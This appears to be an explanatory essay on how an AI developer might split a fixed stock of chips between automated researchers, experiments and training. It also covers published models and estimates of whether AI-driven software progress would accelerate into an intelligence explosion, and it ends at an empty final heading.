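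In *ResearchGym* (February 2026), agents made most of their gains early, and their progress usually levelled off after about nine hours. They then spent much of their additional compute on debugging and repeating similar experiments. This suggests that they lacked good research judgement rather than chips, though newer agents may do better.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that runs which used more of their compute budget tended to score higher. The correlation was 0.55 across 312 runs, even when comparing runs by the same agent on the same model. But the agents chose how much compute to use, and some may have continued because their search was already going well. Randomly assigning budgets would separate this effect from any benefit of the extra compute.

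AI companies could provide useful evidence without running a trial. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, find the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed and call for more data. The group, which includes researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, suggests that governments consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Yearly figures would at least let Whitfill and Wu replace their assumed ratio with real ones.

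## Dividing the same chips between researchers, experiments and training

A developer with a fixed stock of chips cannot add automated researchers without taking chips from experiments or from training the next model.

### How many copies a stock can run

By the rules of thumb given earlier, training a model takes about 6ND FLOP and running it takes about 2N FLOP per token. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) uses the same rules. Training takes about three times as much computation per token because the chips must calculate corrections to the parameters as well as a prediction, and the corrections take about twice as much arithmetic. The chips that trained a model on D tokens can therefore run it on about 3D tokens in the same time, if they are equally efficient at both.

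In 100 days, the hypothetical developer's 100,000 chips can train a Chinchilla-balanced model of 1.7 trillion parameters on 34 trillion tokens. In another 100 days, the same chips could run the finished model on about 10^14 tokens, or 11.8 million a second. If each copy processes 50 tokens a second, the chips can run about 236,000 copies.

This illustration does not describe any company's workforce. It assumes 40% utilisation, as in training, but utilisation is lower when chips generate text, because they spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) assumes 10% for OpenAI's public service in 2024, and at that rate the stock could run only 59,000 copies. Utilisation might be even lower. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 5–20% for reinforcement learning, which consists largely of generating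 text, and its appendix gives 1–10%.

| Parameters used per token | Copies at 40% utilisation | Copies at 10% | Copies at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 trillion | 236,000 | 59,000 | 5,900 |
| 500 billion | 800,000 | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| 170 billion | 2.4 million | 590,000 | 59,000 |

The smaller models could be distilled versions of the large one or mixture-of-experts designs. If the developer always trains the largest Chinchilla-balanced model it can in 100 days, the number of copies it can run grows only with the square root of its chip stock. With four times as many chips, it would train a model twice as large and could run only twice as many copies.

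The speed of 50 tokens a second is also a choice. Dean compares two setups for 1,000 specialised chips of a kind he expected in 2027, running a model of 10 trillion parameters. If each chip holds the whole model and serves 440 copies, the chips run 440,000 copies, each producing 45 tokens a second. If each group of ten chips shares the model and serves only ten copies, the chips run 1,000 copies, each producing 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy is 30 times faster, but the chips produce about 15 times fewer tokens in total, because each fetch of the parameters serves so few copies. The faster setup is worth using only for work that many slower copies cannot divide among themselves.

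### What the copies displace

Suppose the developer pauses training and divides its chips equally between automated researchers and experiments. At 40% utilisation, it has 118,000 researchers, each with less than half a chip for experiments. Over 100 days, each researcher can use 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Nine of them would have to pool their compute for a single run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the amount used to train a notable model in 2023.

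To find a better split, let s be the share of research chips that run copies, leaving 1 − s for experiments. When the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1, the CES function from the previous section becomes the simpler Cobb-Douglas function, in which the pace of research is

Y ∝ s^(1−α) × (1 − s)^α

where α is again the weight on experiment compute. Moving a small share of the chips from experiments to copies raises Y in proportion to (1 − α)/s and lowers it in proportion to α/(1 − s). At the best split, the gain and the loss are equal, so s = 1 − α. Each use should get a share of the chips equal to its exponent or, if the exponents don't add up to 1, proportional to it. With α at one-half, half the chips should run copies. With α at two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill's guess about research budgets suggests, a third should.

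Copies should get a smaller share of the chips if they duplicate each other's work. If their combined output grows with the number of copies to the power of 0.4, labour's exponent falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the best share for copies falls from 50% to 29%. A moderately wrong split slows progress only a little. With equal exponents, a developer that gives copies 25% of the chips instead of 50% still makes 87% of the best possible progress.

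When labour and experiments are complements, the best split also depends on how much labour a chip supplies. Let m measure how much cheaper labour has become relative to experiments: m is 100 if using all the research chips for copies would multiply today's labour 100 times as much as using them all for experiments would multiply today's experiments. The best split is then

s/(1 − s) = ((1 − α)/α)^σ × m^(σ−1)

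where σ is the elasticity of substitution. With α at one-half, this gives the following shares for running copies.

| ρ | σ | m = 10 | m = 100 | m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 41% | 32% | 24% |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 34% | 21% | 12% |
| −1 | 0.50 | 24% | 9% | 3% |

If research labour and experiments are complements, a developer should therefore give copies a smaller share of its chips as each copy needs less compute, though it will still run more of them. At ρ = −0.4, a tenfold fall in the compute needed per copy cuts the share from 34% to 21%, while the number of copies rises about sixfold. If neither input could replace the other at all, the developer should run just enough copies to keep the remaining chips busy with experiments. Human researchers lower the share further, since they supply labour without using chips.

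### Better researchers or more of them

A developer can also get more research from its chips by training a more capable model to do the work. Villalobos and Atkinson studied how far extra training can replace inference, and vice versa. In one experiment, they trained versions of AlphaZero, a game-playing system, on the board game Hex and let them consider different numbers of continuations before each move. A less trained version could partly make up for its weakness by considering more continuations, but this trade-off disappeared as the versions approached perfect play.

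They found similar exchanges in published results for other techniques. The table gives the widest exchange for each, in orders of magnitude (OOMs). The last column uses a formula Epoch AI derived later.

| Technique | Training compute | Inference compute | Best share for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more text | 1.2 OOMs more | 0.7 OOMs less | 37% |
| Pruning, which removes unneeded parameters and retrains the rest | About 1 OOM more | About 1 OOM less | 50% |
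| Searching through possible moves | 1.6 OOMs less | 1.6 OOMs more | 50% |
| Many attempts, when checking them is cheap | 3 OOMs less | 6 OOMs more | 67% |
| Many attempts, when checking them is expensive | 1 OOM less | 1.45 OOMs more | 59% |

Villalobos and Atkinson expect combinations of techniques to save at most about 2 to 3 orders of magnitude, because methods that work in similar ways interfere with each other. They also note that a company might use extra inference to strengthen a model for its own AI research, at a cost per task too high for public use.

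Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* starts from the apparent coincidence that OpenAI seemed to use about as much compute to run its models as to train them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers were training models on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and each token took three times as much compute in training as in generation.

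Epoch AI argues that a company trying to save compute should spend similar amounts of it on training and inference. Suppose the company uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference, and that using ten times as much for training would cut the inference compute it needs to a tenth. It could then get the same results with 10 units of each, reducing the total from 101 to 20.

More generally, suppose that p OOMs of extra training compute save q OOMs of inference compute. Moving a distance t along this exchange changes the total to

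T × 10^(pt) + I × 10^(−qt)

where T is training compute and I is inference compute. If the original T and I were already the cheapest pair, the derivative must be zero at t = 0, so pT = qI. Training should therefore get a share of

q/(p + q)

When 1 OOM of training saves 2 OOMs of inference, training should get two-thirds of the compute. The shares in the table all lie between 37% and 67%, but they are based on the average rate over each full exchange, and the formula should use the rate at the company's current position. One use should get ten times as much compute as the other only if 1 OOM of it saves about 10 OOMs of the other.

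The argument fails once a company knows no further way to reduce inference compute by training more. If inference still uses most of its compute at that point, more training will not restore the balance. The argument also assumes that the company can predict demand for the model.

In its essay on the "train-once-deploy-many" property of AI, Epoch AI turns the same exchange into a formula for output. One assumption is that twice as many copies produce twice as much. The other is that each OOM of training compute can replace c OOMs of inference compute. Together they imply

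output ∝ I × T^c

When c is 1, doubling both kinds of compute quadruples output, because there are twice as many copies and each is twice as productive. This property is more valuable for AI than for people, because a company trains a model once but has to educate every new employee.

A developer with a fixed stock can't double both training and inference compute by buying chips. In Epoch AI's model of a growing economy, copies of the AI make more chips, which then train and run better copies. Without new chips that loop disappears, though training compute can still accumulate over time. If a fixed fraction of the stock goes on training the same model indefinitely, output at c = 1 grows only in proportion to the time spent training. Better software can substitute for new chips, since doubling the efficiency of both training and inference would also quadruple output. The formula works only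 over a limited range, because beyond some level of training, a model gets no better at a given task.

Some of these assumptions suit internal research better than a public service, since a company sets its own automated researchers' workload and has less need to guess demand. But the assumption that doubling the number of copies doubles output suits research much less well than serving customers. Automated researchers may duplicate each other's work or wait for the same experiments. If this reduces the benefit of adding copies but not the benefit of making each one better, the developer should give training a larger share of its chips. With c at 1 and an exponent of 0.4 on the number of copies, training's best share rises from 50% to 71%.

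Making many attempts helps most when a computer can quickly tell which one works. This is true of speeding up code, but testing a training method may take a whole experiment, so the exchange for tasks that take a lot of computing to check is probably a better guide to most AI research.

Epoch AI's formula has no place for those experiments. Calling experiment compute X and combining the formula with the Cobb-Douglas function gives

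Y ∝ (I × T^c)^(1−α) × X^α

The shares for inference (running the researchers), training and experiments are then in the ratio 1 − α to c(1 − α) to α. If c is 1 and α is one-half, each use should get a third of the chips. If α is instead two-thirds, experiments should get half, and training and inference a quarter each. These shares apply over the whole time the model is in use, and the calculation counts only one benefit of training, the better researchers it produces. A company that also wants the new model for its customers has a reason to train more.

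### How companies divide their chips

The best-known figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. According to Epoch AI, press reports based on them put the company's spending on compute that year at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. Whitfill and Wu used the resulting one-to-three ratio of research to training spending to estimate substitution.

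Epoch AI interprets the figures differently. OpenAI had spread its research costs over several years, so Epoch AI assumes a two-year period and doubles the research figure to $2 billion. Nobody outside the company knows how it separates research from training, so Epoch AI combines the two costs into $5 billion for research and development. It then estimates the cost of the final training runs from the models themselves. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumes that 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days.

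The final training runs of all the released models cost about $500 million, or 10% of the $5 billion. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that published their accounts before going public. Final runs took 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for its Hailuo video models, and it falls to about 12% without their training costs. Companies behind the frontier might need fewer experiments because they can copy what already works. MiniMax fits that idea better than Z.ai, but three companies are too few to test it.

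These are shares of spending, and experiments often use chips less efficiently than final runs because researchers wait between runs and fix failed ones. If OpenAI's other research got half as many FLOP per dollar as final runs, final runs would account for about 18% of the FLOP instead of 10%. The accounts also don't show what the companies spent running automated researchers, which in 2024 was probably very little.

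That use has since grown sharply. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had run for less time in total than people had worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

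These amounts may still be a small share of OpenAI's compute. To illustrate with round numbers, if 2,000 researchers used an average of $2,000 of compute each per day, the total would be $1.5 billion a year, or 3% of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spending on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. The chips' actual cost would be lower if customers' prices include a profit. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" for progress and says it may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

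Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* followed eleven days later. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Running 30,000 copies of the 1.7-trillion-parameter model would take 13% of the hypothetical stock of 100,000 chips at 40% utilisation, and 51% at 10%. Dean estimated that Anthropic had the equivalent of about 360,000 H100s at the end of 2024. The same copies would take 3.5% and 14% of that stock, and Anthropic has since acquired more chips. But its models may be larger or smaller than the hypothetical one, and agents spend some of their time waiting for other programs.

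Anthropic also disclosed that about 6% of its AI research compute went to safety work in a sample week in July. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was 12%. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that the company counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. This division by purpose doesn't separate the compute for running agents from the compute for their experiments.

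Forecasters have had to guess at that separation. Dean's forecast is a supplement to *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. He divides the leading company's compute as follows:

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
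| Running automated researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Dean keeps the share for automated researchers at 6% because he expects research labour to be abundant and experiments to be scarce. If 35 to 6 were the best split between experiments and researchers under the Cobb-Douglas function, α would be about 0.85, well above the two-thirds that Ho and Whitfill guessed. But a lower α would also fit if labour and experiments are complements and copies of the researchers need very little compute. Dean calls this part of his work a best guess rather than an informed forecast.

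On the hypothetical stock, 6% of the chips would run 14,000 copies at 40% utilisation, or 3,500 at 10%. Dean's company increases its compute 60-fold between 2024 and late 2027, so it can halve the share for training and still train much larger models. A developer with a fixed stock would halve its training compute by doing the same.

The AI Futures Project later published two proposals for slowing AI development. In one, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose moving compute away from research into new capabilities and towards other uses. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They also give a hypothetical public disclosure, in which a company uses 64% of its compute for research into new capabilities, 19% for customers, 4% for other research and 4% for programs that screen for misuse, with 7% idle.

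In the same example, a developer would gain little by moving compute in the opposite direction. A company that already devotes 64% of its chips to capability research could increase that research compute at most 1.6-fold by using all its chips for it. The company would then have to stop serving customers and would lose the revenue that pays for running the chips.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes regular, externally audited reports on how companies use their compute. Reports that used only broad categories, such as AI research and customer service, would not show how many chips run automated researchers. The workload log on *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), the proposal's original site, lists internal inference separately from research and development, so auditors could work out at least part of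 the split.

Companies can already move chips quickly between projects. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the reinforcement-learning work OpenAI analysed, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, and other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

### When to stop research and start training

A developer that delays a training run can use better methods, but has less time left to train before any given deadline. Suppose it needs a new model in H years, and uses all its chips for research until it switches them all to training. If efficiency grows at a continuous rate g during the research, a run that starts after t years has effective compute proportional to

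e^(gt) × (H − t)

Delaying the start raises the efficiency term at a proportional rate of g and lowers the training term at a proportional rate of 1/(H − t). These rates are equal when 1/g years remain, so that is the best time to start the run. If efficiency grows at its historical rate of 2.7 times a year, g is about 1 and the run should last about a year. At 10 times a year, it should last about five months. At 1.57 times a year, it should last 2.2 years, so a developer with a two-year deadline should start immediately.

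The table shows the effective compute of the final run for the hypothetical developer with a two-year deadline.

| Plan | 1.57× a year | 2.7× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train for 24 months | 2.5 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^27 |
| Research for 12 months, train for 12 | 2.0 × 10^27 | 3.4 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^28 |
| Research for 18 months, train for 6 | 1.2 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^27 | 2.0 × 10^28 |
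| Research for almost 21 months, train for 100 days | 7.5 × 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^27 | 1.8 × 10^28 |

At a research pace of 2.7 times a year, even the worst of these plans gives more than half as much effective compute as the best. The choice of plan matters more when research is very fast or very slow.

A company that keeps buying chips has another reason to delay a training run, because a later run can use more chips. Dean expected the leading company's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year. Combined with efficiency gains of 2.7 times a year, that growth shortens the best length for a run from a year to 5.4 months, close to the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5. A company whose supply of new chips suddenly stopped should therefore make its training runs longer, unless its software progress speeds up enough to offset the loss.

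The calculation assumes that research stops during training, but a company can keep some chips on research and use what it learns in the next model. This is usually better than stopping, because the first chips assigned to research tend to contribute the most. Even so, a long training run commits most of the chips to methods that may be out of date before it ends.

Training sooner has an advantage that the formula leaves out. If the new model is better at research, the developer can start using it in place of the old one earlier. Competition also favours shorter runs. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI could have used more training compute for GPT-5 but would have needed more time to learn how to scale up post-training, and that it probably chose not to wait because of market pressure.

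A developer can avoid part of the dilemma by continuing to improve an existing model. Dean expects post-training to take 95% of the leading company's training compute by late 2027, with no large new pre-training runs that year. The company could then apply new post-training methods to its existing model as soon as they are ready, but a new architecture or a better pre-training method would still have to wait for the next full run.

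## Whether the gains would compound or run down

When AI systems do the research, better software also lets the same chips run more researchers, who may find the next improvement sooner. But ideas get harder to find, so the next improvement takes more work. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

### How long each doubling takes

Economists compare the two effects using the returns to software research, r: the number of doublings in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, that twice as many of them always do twice as much work, and that nothing else holds them back. To double its efficiency, the developer then has to multiply its cumulative research effort by 2^(1/r). Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, but twice as many automated researchers are there to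 supply it. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much work as the last but only 0.89 times as long, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much work and 1.19 times as long, so progress slows down. Ten doublings (a gain of about a thousandfold) take 6.3 times as long as the first doubling at r = 1.2, and 24.6 times as long at r = 0.8. If the first doubling took a month, all ten would take about six months at r = 1.2 and about two years at r = 0.8.

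In practice, researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work and share a limited supply of experiments. In the model that Forethought published in August 2025, Davidson and Houlden therefore multiply the exponent by a number p, the number of doublings in the pace of research that come from doubling the labour at once:

2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Their central value for p is 0.3, the product of 0.6 for duplication and 0.5 for the weight of labour compared with experiments.

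| r | Time for each doubling compared with the last (p = 1) | Time for ten doublings compared with the first (p = 1) | The same with p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83× | 17,900× | 59× |
| 0.8 | 1.19× | 24.6× | 12.8× |
| 1 | 1× | 10× | 10× |
| 1.2 | 0.89× | 6.3× | 8.6× |
| 3.6 | 0.61× | 2.5× | 5.6× |

When p is 0.3, progress speeds up or slows down much more gradually. How long the first doubling takes then matters more over the first three orders of magnitude than whether r is slightly above or below 1.

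The formula cannot hold forever. At r = 1.2 and p = 1, it implies that an unlimited number of doublings would take only about nine times as long as the first, so software would become infinitely good on a definite date. Software would reach the effective limit long before then.

### Estimates of r

Nobody can yet observe r in fully automated research, so researchers estimate it from years in which people did the work. If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, r is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if efficiency doubles every eight months and the number of researchers doubles every twelve, r is 1.5.

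Eth and Davidson gathered efficiency trends from several fields. The compute needed for training halved every 16 months for image classifiers, every 4 to 6 months for translation, and every 25 days for the video game Dota. For language models, they used a halving time of about six months, midway between an estimate of eight months for training and one of about four for the cost of running a model. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which would make r greater than 1. They also note that in computing generally, close to half of all families of algorithms have hardly improved on large problems, so r is not high for all software.

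Tadepalli compares their estimate with others, including one for computer chess from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) and two by Ho and Whitfill.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields of AI | – | 1–4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
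| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli, efficiency only | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. The estimates also depend heavily on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 a year, by the growth rate of staff at leading laboratories, 0.86 a year. (These are logarithmic rates, equivalent to 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold growth a year.) Research and engineering staff across the sector grew by only about 23% a year, and using that rate instead would raise r to 4.4.

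Experiment compute was growing too. Tadepalli cites a calculation by Ho and Whitfill that gives compute about two-thirds of the weight and labour one-third. With those weights, research inputs grew at a rate of 1.15 a year, which lowers r to 0.8.

Even an r of 0.8 may be too high for a developer with a fixed stock of chips. If experiment compute stays the same, doubling the labour raises total research input by only a third of a doubling. The r for feedback from labour is then a third of 0.8, or about 0.27, and progress would slow down quickly. But if small experiments remain informative as models improve, more efficient software also increases the supply of experiments, and r stays at 0.8.

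### From 1.4 to 1.2 by way of 4

Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision. They adjust it step by step to try to account for growing compute and several other differences between past research and a future in which AI does all the research.

| Step | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | – | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable researchers | × 2 | 2.8 |
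| Post-training brings further gains | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Experiment compute no longer grows | reduced by a quarter | 3 |
| Researchers cannot exploit new scales of hardware | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The factor of 2 is based on a broader definition of software. Davidson and Houlden count a capability gain as one doubling if it is as useful for research as running twice as many copies. Small machine-learning experiments suggested that doubling effective training compute is worth about 1.7 such doublings, and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5.

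The reductions for experiment compute and hardware scale both apply to a fixed stock of chips. The 9/16 comes from comparing Epoch AI's nine-month halving time for image classifiers with the sixteen months that Hernandez and Brown measured at fixed accuracy. The correction is crude because the two studies also used different methods. The reduction from 4 to 3 is smaller than Ho and Whitfill's because Davidson and Houlden doubt that growing compute allowed more near-frontier experiments.

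Without the two upward adjustments, r would be about 0.6 before the final subtraction. The case for acceleration on fixed chips therefore depends on AI researchers becoming more capable as well as more numerous. To reflect their uncertainty, Davidson and Houlden use a range from a third of their central value to three times that value. They treat equal ratios within this range as equally likely, which gives r about a 60% chance of starting above 1. That percentage follows from their choice of range, so it isn't additional evidence.

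### A forecast of years compressed into one

Davidson and Houlden combine r with an estimate of how much research would speed up when full automation begins. As in Forethought's interviews, each human researcher is replaced by 30 AI copies that think 30 times as fast. If labour and experiments are equally important, the faster thinking speeds up research by a factor of 30^0.5, or about 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers adds a factor of only 30^0.3, or about 2.8, because parallel researchers duplicate work. Together, the two factors make research about 15 times as fast.

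Other methods gave figures from about 5 to 28 for roughly comparable systems. Davidson and Houlden settled on a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easier improvements. They then ran many simulations, drawing different values for the initial speedup, r, p and the distance to the limit each time.

| Progress at the overall rate of recent years | Chance of fitting it into one year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
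|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They advise readers to trust at most one significant figure. "Overall" progress includes gains from new chips, which they credit with half of recent progress. Making three years of overall progress in one year without new chips would therefore require software to improve six times as fast as before.

The initial speedup is enough to produce much of this result. At 8 times the old pace, a year of research yields eight years of software progress, or four years of overall progress, even if the pace never increases. To achieve at least three years of overall progress in one year, research mainly has to avoid slowing down too soon. Achieving ten years of overall progress in one year would require software progress to average 20 times its old pace, which usually means it must keep accelerating for a long time.

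In the simulations, acceleration doesn't last. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance. If the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, that happens after about 1.8 orders of magnitude, or a 70-fold gain. Software continues to improve after that, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

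The forecast also assumes that scarce experiments never limit how much additional labour can speed up research. In the earlier CES example with ρ at −0.4, the same 900-fold increase in labour made research only 4.8 times as fast, and unlimited labour made it 5.7 times as fast. Neither speedup is enough to fit three years of overall progress into one. Finally, Davidson and Houlden hold experiment compute constant when the copies arrive. A developer that couldn't buy chips to run the copies would have to take some from its experiments, so its initial speedup would be smaller.

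### More researchers, or researchers who can do more

In the models so far, many weak researchers can substitute for a strong one. Tadepalli objects that some number of first-year computer science students would then be as good as Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He divides AI research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. He separates progress in capability, the share of tasks AI can perform, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of inference compute.

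In his model, a software intelligence explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, automated researchers finish their tasks faster and faster, then wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of task, but the developer has to spread the same number of automated researchers over all of them.

He measures each kind of progress by its returns, which must exceed 1. The efficiency returns are the r of 1.07 in the table. The capability returns come from METR's time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes half the time. The formula is

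capability returns = k × s × g_h / ((1 − σ) × g_R)

The horizon's growth rate, g_h, is 1.93 a year, so the horizon doubles every 131 days. Software accounts for a share, s, of 46% of this growth, and the rest came from larger training runs, which a fixed stock of chips would not allow. The constant k, which describes how quickly long tasks become rare, is 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could still do. The growth rate of research labour, g_R, is 0.86. The last input, σ, measures how easily one research task can replace another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61, the value used in *GATE*.

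The result is 3.45, far above 1, but the evidence for it is thinner than the margin suggests. Tadepalli estimated k from METR tasks that take people more than four hours, and only 15 of the tasks with measured times are that long. Using all the tasks longer than one hour lowers k to 0.52 and reduces the capability returns to about 1.4. The returns would also be about 1.4 with the original k if research tasks could not replace one another at all (σ = 0). With both changes, they would be only about 0.5.

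To combine these uncertainties, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs from ranges based on published studies.

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns exceed 1 | 49% |
| Only the capability returns exceed 1 | 37% |
| Only the efficiency returns exceed 1 | 7% |
| Neither exceeds 1 | 7% |

The efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of draws, so efficiency is the more likely bottleneck. At the central estimates, efficiency returns about 6% lower would prevent an explosion.

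The 49% is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, and he warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. Different choices would change it. For example, his efficiency rate of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Gundlach and colleagues' study of inference prices gets half the weight, and their retraining study, the historical estimate for language models and the one for image classifiers get a sixth each. Using the price study alone would give efficiency returns of 1.36. Using the rate of 1.57 times a year that Patel and Han measured in small models would give returns of 0.52, although that rate describes training rather than inference.

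Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, compared with 24% for learning all five other inputs together. The rest depends on how the inputs combine. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, but 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

This ranking applies only to uncertainties inside Tadepalli's model. The model leaves out experiment compute, so its automated researchers never have to wait for a training run. If labour and experiments are strong complements, progress could still slow with both returns above 1, unless better software also supplied more useful experiments. The growth rates in his formula also come from years in which developers were buying chips. If inference became cheaper largely because developers could distil ever larger models, as Byrnes suggests, the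 efficiency rate would fall once training compute stopped growing.

The model may understate the chance of an explosion in other ways. It counts an AI system that outperforms the best people at a task only as a gain in efficiency, which excludes an explosion driven by superhuman judgement about what to research. It also assumes that AI never takes over the last human tasks.

### How much each new model helps

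Cunningham and colleagues avoid modelling research tasks in detail. They follow one improvement around the loop: more efficient algorithms produce a more capable model, a more capable model adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

return to research × gain in research effort per point of capability × capability points per unit of efficiency > 1

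Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research, r in the earlier sections, at 1 because efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of e (2.72). For the gains to compound, each additional point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

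Nobody has measured that effect directly, but Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from the previous two years. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported in a survey that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Each unit of improvement would therefore produce only about 0.6 of the next, and gains would shrink over time without more chips or people.

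Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2–4% per point over the same range. But newer models seem to add more per point than older ones did, so an average over two years may understate the current effect.

The conclusion also depends on the estimated rate of software progress. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, as in Ho's best guess for all training, the return to research would be 2.1 instead of 1. The threshold would drop to about 7%, and the 9% would be enough. But research inputs may also have grown faster than threefold a year lately. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Because the rate of progress and the growth in inputs are both uncertain, the calculation can't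 settle whether the loop is already strong enough.

Cunningham and colleagues describe several ways an acceleration could begin and then stall. AI might improve only part of the software, such as code that a computer can test quickly. By Amdahl's law, the rest would limit the overall gain, so growth would speed up only until the improved part needed few resources.

Scale-dependent improvements could stall progress too. In an extreme example from the paper's appendix, capability is

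min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is fixed at 100, better algorithms help until A reaches 100 and capability reaches 10,000. After that, no further improvement in the algorithms has any effect until the developer gets more compute.

The appendix also gives a reason to expect less severe stagnation. Researchers may have found so many methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips, and a developer that expected no new chips would look for other kinds of methods. No historical data can show how many it would find, since no leading developer has been in that position.

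### Time to go around the loop

Most of these models treat software progress as continuous, but a developer often has to train a new model before an improvement can help with further research. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time one cycle of this feedback loop takes the generation time. Capability cannot grow towards infinity by a definite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. If it stays fixed, each improvement can be larger than the last, but only a finite number can happen before any given date.

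If r is 1.2, p is 1 and the first doubling takes 30 days, the tenth should take about 11 days. A developer whose training runs last 100 days could not put its discoveries to use that quickly. If it cut the runs to 10 days on the same chips, each run would have a tenth of the compute, a loss equal to more than three doublings of efficiency.

Eth and Davidson regard retraining as a real obstacle but expect developers to work around it by using some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which developers do this, and it still supported their forecast of more than three years' progress in one year.

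Growth can be faster than any exponential and still be finite on every date. Forethought gives the example of a research population in which each member's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of the population's size. Forethought also points out that models based only on efficiency describe an explosion in the amount of labour, not in intelligence. These models may understate what is possible, since a developer could improve both.

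### What the companies have measured

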